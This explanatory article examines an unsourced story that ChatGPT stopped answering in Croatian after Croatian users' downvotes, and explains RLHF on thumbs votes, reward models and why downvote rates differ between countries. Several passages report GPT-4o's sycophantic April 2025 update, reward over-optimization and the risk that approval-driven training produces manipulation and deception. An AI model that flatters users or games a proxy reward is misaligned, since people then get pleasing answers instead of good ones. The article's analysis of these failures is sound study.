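# How uneven downvoting across countries can teach a chat model to avoid a language

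## How chat models are trained on users' thumbs votes

According to a widely repeated report, a ChatGPT model stopped answering in Croatian because Croatian users pressed thumbs-down more often than others and OpenAI trained the model on those votes. The translation company Ciklopea repeats the report in *Lost in Translation*, calling it "a popular story from the AI community" without naming a source.

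ChatGPT and similar products put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer, and pressing either is a thumbs vote. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it teaches its models in part by "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback". Researchers at Meta have since published two accounts of training on the reactions of Meta's users. Votes change a model's answers indirectly, through a second model.

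### From web text to reward training

A large language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, much of it from the web. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues a text rather than answering a question. The lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* shows how two models responded to an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The chat model Tülu 3 405B named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

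Much of that difference comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training the model on example answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these are ideal responses that people or existing models wrote.

Reinforcement learning comes last. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The model produces too many responses in this stage for people to rate, so developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a reward model as a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers use that number as the reward.

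*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as three linked processes: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, and optimizing the chat model against it. Developers usually repeat this cycle several times. The standard version dates from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues.

In reinforcement learning, the chat model being trained is called a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. For a question in Croatian, the possible answers include good Croatian ones, bad Croatian ones, English ones and refusals, and the policy gives each of them some probability, however small. The reference model is the chat model as it was before reward training. Developers keep a frozen copy of it for use in the training objective.

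### Comparing two answers, voting on one

The usual data for a reward model come from paid raters. A rater sees one prompt with two answers, A and B, and picks the better one, which makes a paired comparison. To turn a pile of such choices into scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores one point higher than B, σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so A should win about 73 out of 100 comparisons.

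*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, gives the matching training rule. For each comparison, the reward model's penalty is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the score it gives an answer. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Training lowers the total penalty, which pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

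A thumbs vote has no B. The user sees one answer and presses a button, or far more often presses nothing. For an unpaired vote of this kind the natural choice is a logistic model:

P(thumbs-up) = σ(r)

The inverse of σ is the logit, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). If 80% of the votes on an answer are thumbs-up, a well-fitted reward model should give that answer a score near logit(0.8) ≈ 1.39. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) inferred from OpenAI's account that the company had trained a reward model on single answers in roughly this way, which he thought unusual but possible. OpenAI's account contains no formula, so the logistic model here is the textbook version and may differ from the one used for ChatGPT.

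Rater severity is how readily a person or group gives a bad rating to an answer of fixed quality. The subtraction in the Bradley–Terry formula cancels it out, which matters a good deal when votes come from different countries. If a severe rater marks every answer down by three points, scores of 2 and 1 become −1 and −2. The difference is still 1, so the chance that A wins stays the same.

When users vote on single answers instead of comparing two, differences in how strictly they vote don't cancel out. Suppose an answer gets 80% thumbs-up from a lenient group of users and 50% from a harsh group. The same answer should then score 1.39 (the log-odds of a thumbs-up) based on the lenient group's votes, but 0 based on the harsh group's. In Nie and colleagues' set-up, the model that predicts votes receives the instructions, the conversation and the answer, but no separate field for how strict the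 voter is.

A reward model's baseline score also depends on what the developer counts as a "no". In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), also at Meta, used heart reactions instead of thumbs and labelled every answer without a heart as a 0, whether the user disliked it or just moved on. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so they oversampled the answers with hearts until these made up 10% of a million training examples. That step alone raises the baseline from logit(0.001) ≈ −6.9 to logit(0.1) ≈ −2.2, even though the answers are no better. A reward model trained only on answers that drew a vote has yet another baseline, because it predicts which button a voter will press rather than whether a user will vote.

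"More downvotes" is ambiguous in the same way. The downvote rate is the share of thumbs votes that are thumbs-down. If 1,000 answers draw six thumbs-up and four thumbs-down, the downvote rate is 40%, not 0.4%.

### The training objective

With a reward model in hand, the developer searches for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of an answer y that the policy writes to a prompt x. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π_ref. The divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, and it equals zero when the two models agree exactly. The number β sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

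Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and the reward is 1 for one answer and 0 for the other. A policy that gives the rewarded answer a probability of 90% raises the expected reward by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9, and has a divergence of 0.37 from the reference model. With β = 0.1, the penalty for this divergence is 0.04, much less than the gain. With β = 2, the penalty is 0.74, which exceeds the gain, and the best policy gives the rewarded answer a probability of only about 62%.

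A large β keeps the chat model close to its earlier behavior, including which languages it was likely to answer in. This limits both the harm from the reward's mistakes and the benefit from what it gets right. With a small β, the reward model's scores determine nearly everything. Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that training with a larger β may need more steps to get equally far from the reference model.

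The r in this objective often blends several rewards. Han and colleagues gave their helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and their safety reward 0.3, both trained on experts' paired judgements. They then tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on the reward from users' hearts. OpenAI also uses several reward signals and says that their relative weighting shapes the resulting model. The harm a faulty vote-based reward does therefore depends on its weight and on how the other rewards score the same answers, as well as on how faulty it is.

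### Why developers want votes, and what votes miss

The LessWrong post *Targeted manipulation and deception emerge when optimizing* points out that user feedback is free to collect and potentially far more abundant than paid labels. Even at Han and colleagues' rate of one reaction per thousand messages, a service that handles 100 million messages a day would collect 100,000 reactions in that time. Votes also save developers work in smaller languages, since paid comparisons in Croatian, for example, require finding and instructing people who read Croatian well.

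Thumbs votes also come from people using the model for a real purpose. Han and colleagues argue that expert raters, who work from guidelines, may not share everyday users' priorities. Paid raters also don't represent the world's population. Casper and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which roughly half of the raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals.

Votes do carry information. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues compared votes with a more objective outcome, whether a new user of Meta's assistant was still active between the eighth and fourteenth day. A thumbs-up share ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 5% higher odds of staying active, and a thumbs-down share ten points higher with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, though the analysis controlled for factors such as the number of prompts on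 the first day.

The developer wants good answers, but nobody can measure answer quality directly at scale. Training can instead raise the reward model's score, a measurable substitute called a proxy reward. With thumbs votes, the score is two steps removed from quality, because it stands in for users' votes, which themselves stand in for the quality of the answer.

The first step can go wrong in several ordinary ways. Users seldom react well when a chat model refuses a request, even when it should refuse, and Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals as a result. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this. A missing vote is also hard to interpret. In a survey of 526 ChatGPT users reported in *Constraining Participation* (2024), 27 respondents said they had not submitted feedback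 because they didn't know they could, and 21 said they lacked the time or interest. Lambert understands why frustrated users press thumbs-down but has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who considers it important and understudied whether the person who rates an answer also wrote the prompt. With thumbs votes, the same person always does both. Casper and colleagues note that developers who save money by using free data from product users can end up with biased or even poisoned feedback.

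The second step fails when training optimizes the chat model too far. Lambert's textbook calls this over-optimization. As the proxy score rises, performance on the real goal improves for a while and then gets worse. Lambert presents a test in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimized a chat model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other, although both had learned from the same kind of judgement.

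A proxy can also reward something nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces repeated mentions of goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's metaphors to a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with the creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The company applied the reward only in the Nerdy condition, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI's explanation doesn't involve thumbs votes, but it makes it harder to assume that a reward applied in one part of a product will affect only that part.

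Some developers keep votes in a secondary role. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering and made paid raters' preferences their main reward. They trained models to predict user signals, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but used only two of these models, one for thumbs-up and one for whether the user keeps chatting, and only for rejection sampling. In that method, the developer generates several answers to a prompt, keeps those with the best scores and fine-tunes the chat model on them. OpenAI, by contrast, included thumbs votes in the reward for its April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, which it withdrew within days. Before a release, OpenAI also gives the candidate model to a small number of users and compares thumbs votes, among other measures, so votes can affect which model the public gets even if no reward model is trained on them.

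### Locale, avoidance and degradation

A user's locale is the country and language setting under which a company counts them. Nie and colleagues track locale and language, among other dimensions, when they select conversations for training, so that the sample covers their different user populations. Locale only roughly indicates the language of a conversation. Someone with a Croatian setting may write in English, and a Croatian speaker in Vienna may have a German setting.

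"Stopped answering in Croatian" could describe two different faults. In language avoidance, the model answers in another language, or declines to answer, when it should have used the user's language. In language degradation, the model still answers in the user's language, but less well than before. Avoidance is easy to spot because anyone can see that a Croatian question got an English reply. Detecting degradation requires someone who reads the language well and a record of how the model used to write.

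Ciklopea gives an example of the kind of error a Croatian reader would notice. A message in Croatian tells a customer that their account has been closed for technical reasons, but the word for "technical" is in Serbian Cyrillic. This sentence alone cannot show that the model's Croatian got worse, because there is no earlier answer to compare it with. Ciklopea's article also offers two explanations for such errors that are unrelated to votes: a shortage of good training text in the smaller South Slavic languages, and the close resemblance between those languages.

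## The report that ChatGPT stopped answering in Croatian

The Croatian story has no known author, date or original wording. A brief search of the general web found only one account, Ciklopea's, which is secondhand. The search hardly covered talks, interviews and social media posts by OpenAI staff, so a first-hand account may still exist. The only evidence that the story is widespread is that Ciklopea calls it "popular".

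Ciklopea's article dates from about 2025 (in 2026, the company's site listed it as one year old). It tells the story in one sentence, under the heading "Reinforcement Bias", as the last of three explanations for AI's trouble with South Slavic languages. According to the article, Croatian users downvoted "too many outputs", which accidentally taught GPT to "stop trying", and it "stopped speaking Croatian". Ciklopea doesn't give downvote rates or name a model version.

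### How the wording changes the story

In the fuller version, Croatians press thumbs-down more often than other users, and OpenAI trains a model on their votes. Ciklopea's sentence leaves out both OpenAI and the comparison with other users.

The comparison between countries matters because "too many" downvotes need not mean more than elsewhere. If the downvote rate were 40% both in Croatia and everywhere else, Croatians would cast many downvotes, but a difference between countries couldn't explain the reported change. It's also unclear whether "Croatian users" means people in Croatia or people writing in Croatian, and only votes on Croatian answers directly affect what a reward model learns about Croatian.

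OpenAI has to train, test and release a new model before votes can change what users see, and a model that had stopped answering in Croatian would have passed through all of those steps. Leaving out the company makes it look as if ChatGPT learns from votes as they come in.

The phrase "stop trying" makes the report even less clear, because a model has no effort to withdraw. The change could have been language avoidance, language degradation or a mixture of the two. "Stopped speaking Croatian" sounds like avoidance, but "stop trying" would also fit a model that still answers in Croatian, only badly. Ciklopea also calls this a feedback loop, which would require Croatian answers to get worse, draw more downvotes and then get worse again, but the story includes only one round of votes.

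Retellings can quickly depart from the original even when it is easy to find. When OpenAI first explained why its April 2025 update had made GPT‑4o so flattering, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update*, this became "short-term user approval signals". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), OpenAI had given immediate "thumbs up" signals too much influence. The Decoder's paraphrase was roughly right, since OpenAI mentioned thumbs votes elsewhere in the same post and confirmed their role a few days later. But readers could check that paraphrase against OpenAI's own words, which they can't do with the Croatian story.

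### Four claims and their support

The story combines four claims: Croatian users downvoted more than others, votes were used in training, the model stopped using Croatian, and the downvotes caused it to stop. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

OpenAI has confirmed that it used users' votes in training, at least for the April 2025 update. Whether it also did so for the model that reportedly stopped answering in Croatian depends on which model that was.

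The higher downvote rate is plausible, but no figures support it. OpenAI could calculate the rate for each country from its own records, but outsiders can't see the votes or the number of people voting.

The claim that the model stopped using Croatian is also unsupported, although it should be the easiest to document, since any Croatian user could have saved a conversation in which a Croatian question got an English reply. Ciklopea's article contains no such conversation. Its one Croatian example is the customer message with a Serbian Cyrillic word in it, and the rest of that message is in Croatian. The other two samples are what Ciklopea describes as a mix of Polish, Slovak and Czech, and a Slovak sentence that switches to Cyrillic partway through. All three samples show languages being mixed, which is a different fault from no longer answering in Croatian.

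A few saved conversations wouldn't show how far the change went, either. Suppose language fidelity for Croatian fell from 99% to 90%. Someone who asks ten questions a day would get an answer in the wrong language about once a day, instead of once every ten days. That person might well tell friends that ChatGPT had stopped speaking Croatian, even though most of its answers would still be in Croatian.

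The causal claim is the weakest of the four, because it requires the other three to be true and other causes to be ruled out. Ruling them out is hard with ChatGPT's updates. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT‑4o in the model's first year. Each involved new post-training, and OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately before combining them in one model. If Croatian answers had changed after one of these updates, there would have been several possible causes. The Croatian story gives a single cause without hedging, whereas OpenAI, with all its own data on the April 2025 update, wrote only that each change "may have played a part" in the model's flattery.

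Someone outside OpenAI could have noticed a switch to English, but only someone with access to the company's data could have traced it to Croatian votes. So the story is either an insider's account repeated without its source or an outsider's guess. An outsider could easily have guessed it, since every ChatGPT user can see the thumbs buttons.

### When OpenAI began training on votes

A date would help narrow down which model the story is about. OpenAI wrote in its post of 2 May 2025 that the April update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on thumbs votes from ChatGPT. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, took this to be the first time the company had used such a reward, and considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that this "appears to be" the first time votes had influenced the model in this way, because the company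 had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both men were interpreting the post and cited no other evidence.

If they are right, no ChatGPT model before April 2025 could have lost its Croatian through a reward based on votes. But OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt. In late April, the company wrote in the present tense that it teaches its models partly with thumbs votes, though it wrote this after the update and may have meant only the new reward. Its 2 May post is a better hint, because it lists among the update's changes an attempt to "better incorporate user feedback". The word "better" suggests that the company was already incorporating feedback in some form.

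Lambert writes that OpenAI trains on user feedback data, "likely indirectly". For example, OpenAI could have used votes to choose which conversations to include in supervised fine-tuning. It hasn't said that it did this, but something similar would reconcile the two posts. The most natural reading seems to be that votes had a weaker influence on earlier models and became a reward in their own right in April 2025.

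The April 2025 model is the only one that OpenAI has confirmed training with a vote-based reward, but it doesn't fit the report well. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday, which took about another day. That left users very little time to notice that the model had stopped answering in Croatian, let alone for anyone to trace the cause. OpenAI's 2 May account of what went wrong doesn't mention Croatian or any difference between countries.

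An earlier model would have been available for longer, but it fits only if votes reached its training indirectly, or if Lowe and Willison are wrong about the reward. OpenAI's silence about Croatian in that period is weak evidence against a fault, because a fault in one smaller language could easily have gone unmentioned. The company admitted that it hadn't announced the April update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had lacked detail.

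The model could also be a later one, if Ciklopea's article came out late enough. After the April failure, OpenAI didn't promise to stop using votes in training, but it did promise to announce even subtle updates and explain known limitations. If it kept that promise and knew that a later release had lost Croatian, the notes for that release should mention it.

The model may also never have been released. OpenAI could have trained a candidate on votes, found in testing that it had stopped answering in Croatian, and dropped it. That would explain how the story could circulate in what Ciklopea calls "the AI community" without examples from Croatian users. The usual wording would then be wrong, because the public version of ChatGPT would have kept answering in Croatian. There is no direct evidence for this explanation, but it needs fewer coincidences than the one about the April release.

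### The missing details

OpenAI could settle most of these questions by publishing a few facts:

- the model's version and the dates of the change
- the downvote rates in Croatia and elsewhere, with the number of votes behind them
- what the model did instead of answering in Croatian
- how staff noticed the fault and traced it to votes
- what they changed, and whether the Croatian answers came back

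It is unclear how staff noticed the problem, since it would barely have changed the totals from OpenAI's pre-release user tests. Suppose a test reached 100,000 people and one in 200 of them, or 500 people, wrote in Croatian. If they voted as often as everyone else and all their votes changed from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, the overall thumbs-up share would fall by only half a percentage point. Somebody would have had to look at Croatian separately, or a Croatian speaker would have had to complain.

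OpenAI has published this kind of detail about other faults. It dated the April 2025 failure to the day. A year later it explained why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, and Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reproduced part of the prompt behind the "Nerdy" personality that OpenAI had identified as the source. Nothing comparable about Croatian has turned up. This is only a modest reason for doubt, because the other two faults were obvious to English-speaking users and to the press. Within days of the April update, Willison had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. A fault that only Croatian speakers could see would have put much less pressure on OpenAI to explain it.

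The search found no other case in which a source blames users' votes for a model abandoning a language, whether in ChatGPT or another product. It wasn't aimed specifically at finding one, so this is only weak evidence that no other case exists. The goblins aren't such a case, since OpenAI traced them to a reward for a personality. The flattery of April 2025 comes closer, because OpenAI partly blamed votes for it, but it affected the model's tone rather than which language it used.

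## Why downvote rates differ between countries and languages

Suppose OpenAI's records showed a higher downvote rate in Croatia than elsewhere. Croatian users might judge answers of the same quality more harshly (rater severity). They might be just as satisfied as other users, but vote less often when they are satisfied (self-selection). Or they might be getting worse answers. Each of these can produce the same downvote rate, but only the last means that the model's Croatian needs work.

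### Who bothers to vote

Suppose users in two locales are satisfied with 90% of the answers they get. In the first locale, users vote on 2% of the answers that satisfy them and 10% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 answers, 90,000 satisfy users and get 1,800 thumbs-up, while the other 10,000 get 1,000 thumbs-down. The downvote rate is 1,000 out of 2,800 votes, or about 36%.

In the second locale, dissatisfied users vote just as often, but satisfied users vote on only 0.5% of answers. The locale therefore produces 450 thumbs-up and the same 1,000 thumbs-down, so the downvote rate rises to about 69%.

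Users in both locales downvote equally often, once per 100 answers. Ciklopea wrote that Croatians downvoted "too many outputs", which could mean a high number of downvotes or a high downvote rate.

The general rule is easier to see with odds, meaning the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up:

downvote odds = (share dissatisfied / share satisfied) × (voting rate when dissatisfied / voting rate when satisfied)

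This gives 1/9 × 5 ≈ 0.56 in the first locale and 1/9 × 20 ≈ 2.2 in the second. Self-selection changes the second fraction. Severity and answer quality both change the first fraction, since a user may be dissatisfied because the answer is bad or because the user is hard to please.

The table shows several ways of getting from 36% to 69%, again for 100,000 answers. The voting rates are invented for illustration.

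| Situation | Answers that satisfy | Voting rate when satisfied | Voting rate when dissatisfied | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Downvote rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 2% | 10% | 1,800 | 1,000 | 36% |
| Satisfied users vote less | 90% | 0.5% | 10% | 450 | 1,000 | 69% |
| Dissatisfied users vote more | 90% | 2% | 40% | 1,800 | 4,000 | 69% |
| Fewer answers satisfy | 69% | 2% | 10% | 1,380 | 3,100 | 69% |

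The last row could describe a locale with worse answers or one with stricter users, and the vote counts would be the same in both cases. The total number of votes doesn't identify the cause either. It halves when satisfied users vote less, but rises both when dissatisfied users vote more and when fewer answers satisfy users.

A drop in voting changes a country's downvote rate only if it affects satisfied and dissatisfied users differently. Some of the ChatGPT users surveyed in *Constraining Participation* hadn't known that they could give feedback, and a badly translated interface might make that more common in one country. But if the interface halved the voting rates of both groups, the downvote rate would stay at 36%.

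Unhappy users can also stop using the product, which lowers the downvote rate. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) analyzed messages to ChatGPT and found that expressions of frustration were among the strongest negative predictors of continued engagement. Han and colleagues similarly found that new users who gave more thumbs-down were somewhat less likely to stay active.

Suppose half of a locale's users are demanding and satisfied with 60% of answers, while the other half are easygoing and satisfied with 90%. They all ask the same number of questions and vote at the first locale's rates. Their downvote rate is about 63%. If four-fifths of the demanding users then leave, the rate falls to 47%, even though the model's answers haven't improved. A language in which the model does badly could therefore end up with a fairly normal downvote rate and few users.

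A developer can't calculate these voting rates from its logs, because users who don't vote leave no record of whether they were satisfied. It can only estimate them, for example by asking a random sample of users what they thought of an answer.

### How strictly people rate

Survey researchers have studied something close to rater severity for decades. *Response style differences in cross-national research* (Harzing, Brown and colleagues, 2012) defines a response style as a tendency to answer questions systematically regardless of their content. Some people favor the ends of a five-point scale, and others stay near the middle. Some tend to agree with any statement, which researchers call acquiescence.

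People's habits in answering surveys, known as response styles, vary between countries. Across 26 countries, they were related to national characteristics such as power distance (how far people accept unequal power), collectivism and extraversion. The resulting bias can seriously threaten comparisons between countries, according to *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017), a post on the website of the management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing.

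It is harder to say how these habits would affect thumbs votes. Thumbs buttons have no middle option, so someone who would rate an answer three out of five seems most likely not to vote. A country whose people favor the ends of the scale might cast more votes of both kinds. If its users voted on 4% of satisfying answers and 20% of disappointing ones, twice the first locale's rates, the downvote rate would still be 36%. Acquiescence would probably lower the rate. The rate would rise only if users set a higher bar for a good answer than others do, and favoring the ends of a scale is not evidence of that.

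The language of a questionnaire also affects how people answer it. *Does Language Influence Response Styles?* (Harzing, 2004) tested this in fourteen countries. In the 26-country data, people gave more middle answers to questionnaires in English and more extreme answers to those in their native language. If the same held for chat models, a Croatian who writes to ChatGPT in English might vote differently from one who writes in Croatian, and the same person might vote differently depending on which language they used that day. A downvote rate for the Croatian locale would combine votes from chats in both languages.

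A more basic reason not to apply survey results to a button is that differences in response style between nationalities can change with the format of the question. *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons* (Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras, 2006) found this in a quasi-experiment. The post on Harzing's website has a smaller example. People who had learned more about differences between countries gave more extreme answers to questions about behavior, probably because they were more confident, but not to questions about performance. If a national difference can shift between two kinds of survey question, we shouldn't expect it to hold for an optional button under a chatbot's answer.

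Harzing and colleagues also point out that there is little systematic research on why response styles vary. This research has turned up no figure for Croatia, so it gives no reason to think Croatians are unusually strict. The ChatGPT story gives no reason either, because the downvotes it attributes to Croatian strictness are the only sign of that strictness.

### Why Croatian answers may be worse

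The third explanation has more evidence, though most of it is indirect. Croatian is close to Serbian, Bosnian and Montenegrin, and speakers of one can mostly understand the others. According to *OpenLID-v3* (2026), which describes a program for identifying the language of a text, the four languages differ in vocabulary and some grammatical features, most notably in how they spell an old Slavic vowel called jat. Milk is *mlijeko* in Croatian and usually *mleko* in Serbian. A sentence that uses a Serbian word or spelling can therefore be clear to a Croatian reader but still be incorrect Croatian.

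Telling the languages apart is a problem even before training starts. Developers sort web text by language with a program called a language identifier. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which presents a very large multilingual collection of web text, reports that its identifier had no category for Serbian in the Latin alphabet, so it labelled most of those documents as Bosnian and some as Croatian. The HPLT team found this by inspecting the data, and postponed training one family of models on Bosnian, Croatian and Latin-script Serbian. If a chat model's training text were sorted this way, it would include some Serbian labelled "Croatian".

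The mixing may be less severe for Croatian than for its neighbors. In a test described in *OpenLID-v3*, a native speaker of Croatian checked 402 sentences that an earlier identifier had labeled Bosnian and 402 that it had labeled Croatian. The speaker found that 114 of the Bosnian labels (about 28%) and 13 of the Croatian labels (about 3%) were wrong. One sentence was valid in both Croatian and Serbian, so even a careful reader can't always assign a short text to one language.

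Serbian also uses two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic, while standard Croatian uses Latin. The letters correspond so directly that a simple program can convert one script into the other. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) converted its test sentences this way, after getting the Serbian text from Google Translate's API, which returns Cyrillic by default. A model that treats a Croatian request as Serbian may therefore get the script wrong as well as the words. That is a plausible source of the Cyrillic word in Ciklopea's Croatian customer message, though nobody has traced that error.

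Croatian users have complained about this more recently. In March 2026, the Croatian newspaper Večernji list reported on a Reddit thread about ChatGPT's strange behavior. Some users said it had begun answering in Cyrillic even though they had asked for Croatian in the Latin alphabet. The report is anecdotal, and it doesn't count such replies, attribute them to training, or mention thumbs votes.

Most of the thread was about other things. The user who started it had asked for a chicken stew recipe and was annoyed that ChatGPT kept ending its answers with teasers, such as an offer to reveal a trick that cooks use. Večernji list links the teasers to GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI released at the beginning of that month. Another user complained about a wrong estimate of how many footballs fit in a cage. If these people pressed thumbs-down, their votes would have raised Croatia's downvote rate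 over faults that have little to do with Croatian. Even a problem that annoys users everywhere can widen the gap between countries if users in one country are more likely to vote on it.

Croatian also has far less text for models to learn from than English, and the amount of text clearly matters for other languages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models in 30 languages. In one task, a model translated English text into another language and back, and a panel of other models judged how well the result preserved the original meaning. Translation quality rose with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (correlation 0.86). The penalty for languages with little text has shrunk in newer models.

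Burkert and colleagues, who work for the language-services company RWS, didn't test Croatian or Serbian. The closest languages they tested are Polish and Czech, which make up about 2% and 1% of Common Crawl, compared with 41% for English. Their other task suggests why a model's command of a small language can look better than it is. Linguists wrote sentences that depend on grammar English lacks, and models had to decide whether each one contained an error. One Czech example used the dative after a verb that requires the genitive, and three of the five models used to select the sentences missed it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model reached only 0.36, and models were more likely to miss an error than to flag a correct sentence. Burkert and colleagues chose sentences that had already fooled other models, so results would be better on ordinary text. Still, a model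 that writes fluent Croatian could make mistakes that it wouldn't recognize but a native speaker would notice at once.

Tests on Croatian itself suggest a smaller gap, but they measure a different skill, text classification. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) had models label the sentiment and topic of parliamentary speeches in English, Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian. They scored the labels with macro-F1, which counts rare categories as much as common ones. GPT-4o scored lower on the three South Slavic languages than on English, by 4 points for sentiment and 8 for topic. For GPT-5 the gaps were 2 and 5 points. Even Llama 3.3, which officially supports eight languages, none of them South Slavic, didn't do dramatically worse.

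So these models understand Croatian fairly well, but the task didn't test whether they can write it, because they only had to read a speech and return a digit. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues also wrote all the instructions in English and ran each model once.

The wider set of South Slavic tests also doesn't measure whether Croatian readers find an answer well written, the factor most likely to decide how they vote on its language. CLASSLA, a research center for these languages, keeps a public dashboard of model results on sentiment, topic and genre classification and on commonsense reasoning (Kuzman Pungeršek, 2026, *CLASSLA LLM Evaluation Dashboard for South Slavic Languages*). In its review of the year, CLASSLA (2025) says it also helped develop a commonsense test covering 116 languages and dialects, including Chakavian, a dialect spoken on the Croatian coast.

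Even a moderate gap in quality would noticeably change the downvote rate. At the first locale's voting rates, a fall in satisfaction from 90% to 80% raises the downvote rate from 36% to 56%. The benchmark scores can't be converted into satisfaction, but they are easily consistent with a gap of that size in written answers.

### Evidence from chat logs

Chat logs are more direct evidence because they contain real conversations. *An bhfuil Gaeilge agat?* (Creo, 2024) analyzed about 780,000 conversations in 28 European languages from two public collections. The collections had no votes to use, and Creo knew of no large multilingual dataset with labels for answer quality, so he labeled 1,000 examples by hand. He then trained a classifier to judge from a user's next message whether the previous answer had satisfied them. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most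 common label.

Satisfaction tended to be higher among speakers of Romance languages and lower among speakers of Bulgarian, Greek and Hungarian. Croatian doesn't fit a pattern of lower satisfaction in eastern Europe. In Creo's chart, the satisfied share is roughly 67% for Croatian and 63% for English. But the Croatian figure appears to come from only about 48 conversations, so the true share could easily be between 53% and 80%. The logs also predate the April 2025 update, and the classifier needed a follow-up message, so it missed users who gave up after one bad answer.

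Creo also measured the tone of users' opening messages. Croatian messages were slightly more negative than English ones, scoring 0.30 against 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, but scores within each language had a spread of about 0.20, so language is a poor guide to an individual user's tone. Bulgarian opening messages were the least negative of all 28 languages even though Bulgarian speakers were among the less satisfied, so a negative tone is evidently not the same as dissatisfaction.

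People may also show dissatisfaction differently from one language to another. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that disappointed them, and tried to detect that disappointment from what they wrote next. In English, it helped to compare a message with the user's previous one, which raised one detection method's score from 20% to about 33% (random guessing would get about 18%). In Polish, the same comparison added almost nothing, and knowing which answer the user was replying to helped much more.

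Individual conversations suggest some reasons. One Polish user repeated nearly the same request after a disappointing answer but typed it without the Polish accent marks, and the method missed the repetition. The same could happen in Croatian, since people often drop the marks from č, š and ž in casual typing. A Japanese user also repeated a request in similar words but hadn't marked the answer as disappointing.

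The samples are far too small to compare countries, with 107 conversations in English, 26 in Japanese, 20 in Polish and 6 in Spanish. Disappointing answers preceded 13% of the Polish messages and 26% of the Japanese ones, but the Polish and Spanish sets both contain exactly as many such messages as conversations. That looks more like a result of how the data were collected than a national habit. Saito and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of culture and language from those of sample size.

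In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the view that user feedback is too noisy to use. They took critical remarks from real English conversations and had a model judge which ones should apply to everyone asking the same question. It judged that 47.9% should. The others were personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards says it should be vegan. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the model's judgments in a sample.

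When asked to revise an answer, a large model fixed the user's complaint in 89% of cases if it saw the user's useful remark and 70% if it didn't. A small model did so in 53% and 26% of cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier work had underrated feedback partly because the models used as judges often preferred the revision that hadn't fixed the problem. A thumbs-down carries much less information than these remarks, since a cook who wanted a vegan recipe and a cook who got a wrong oven temperature would both press the same button.

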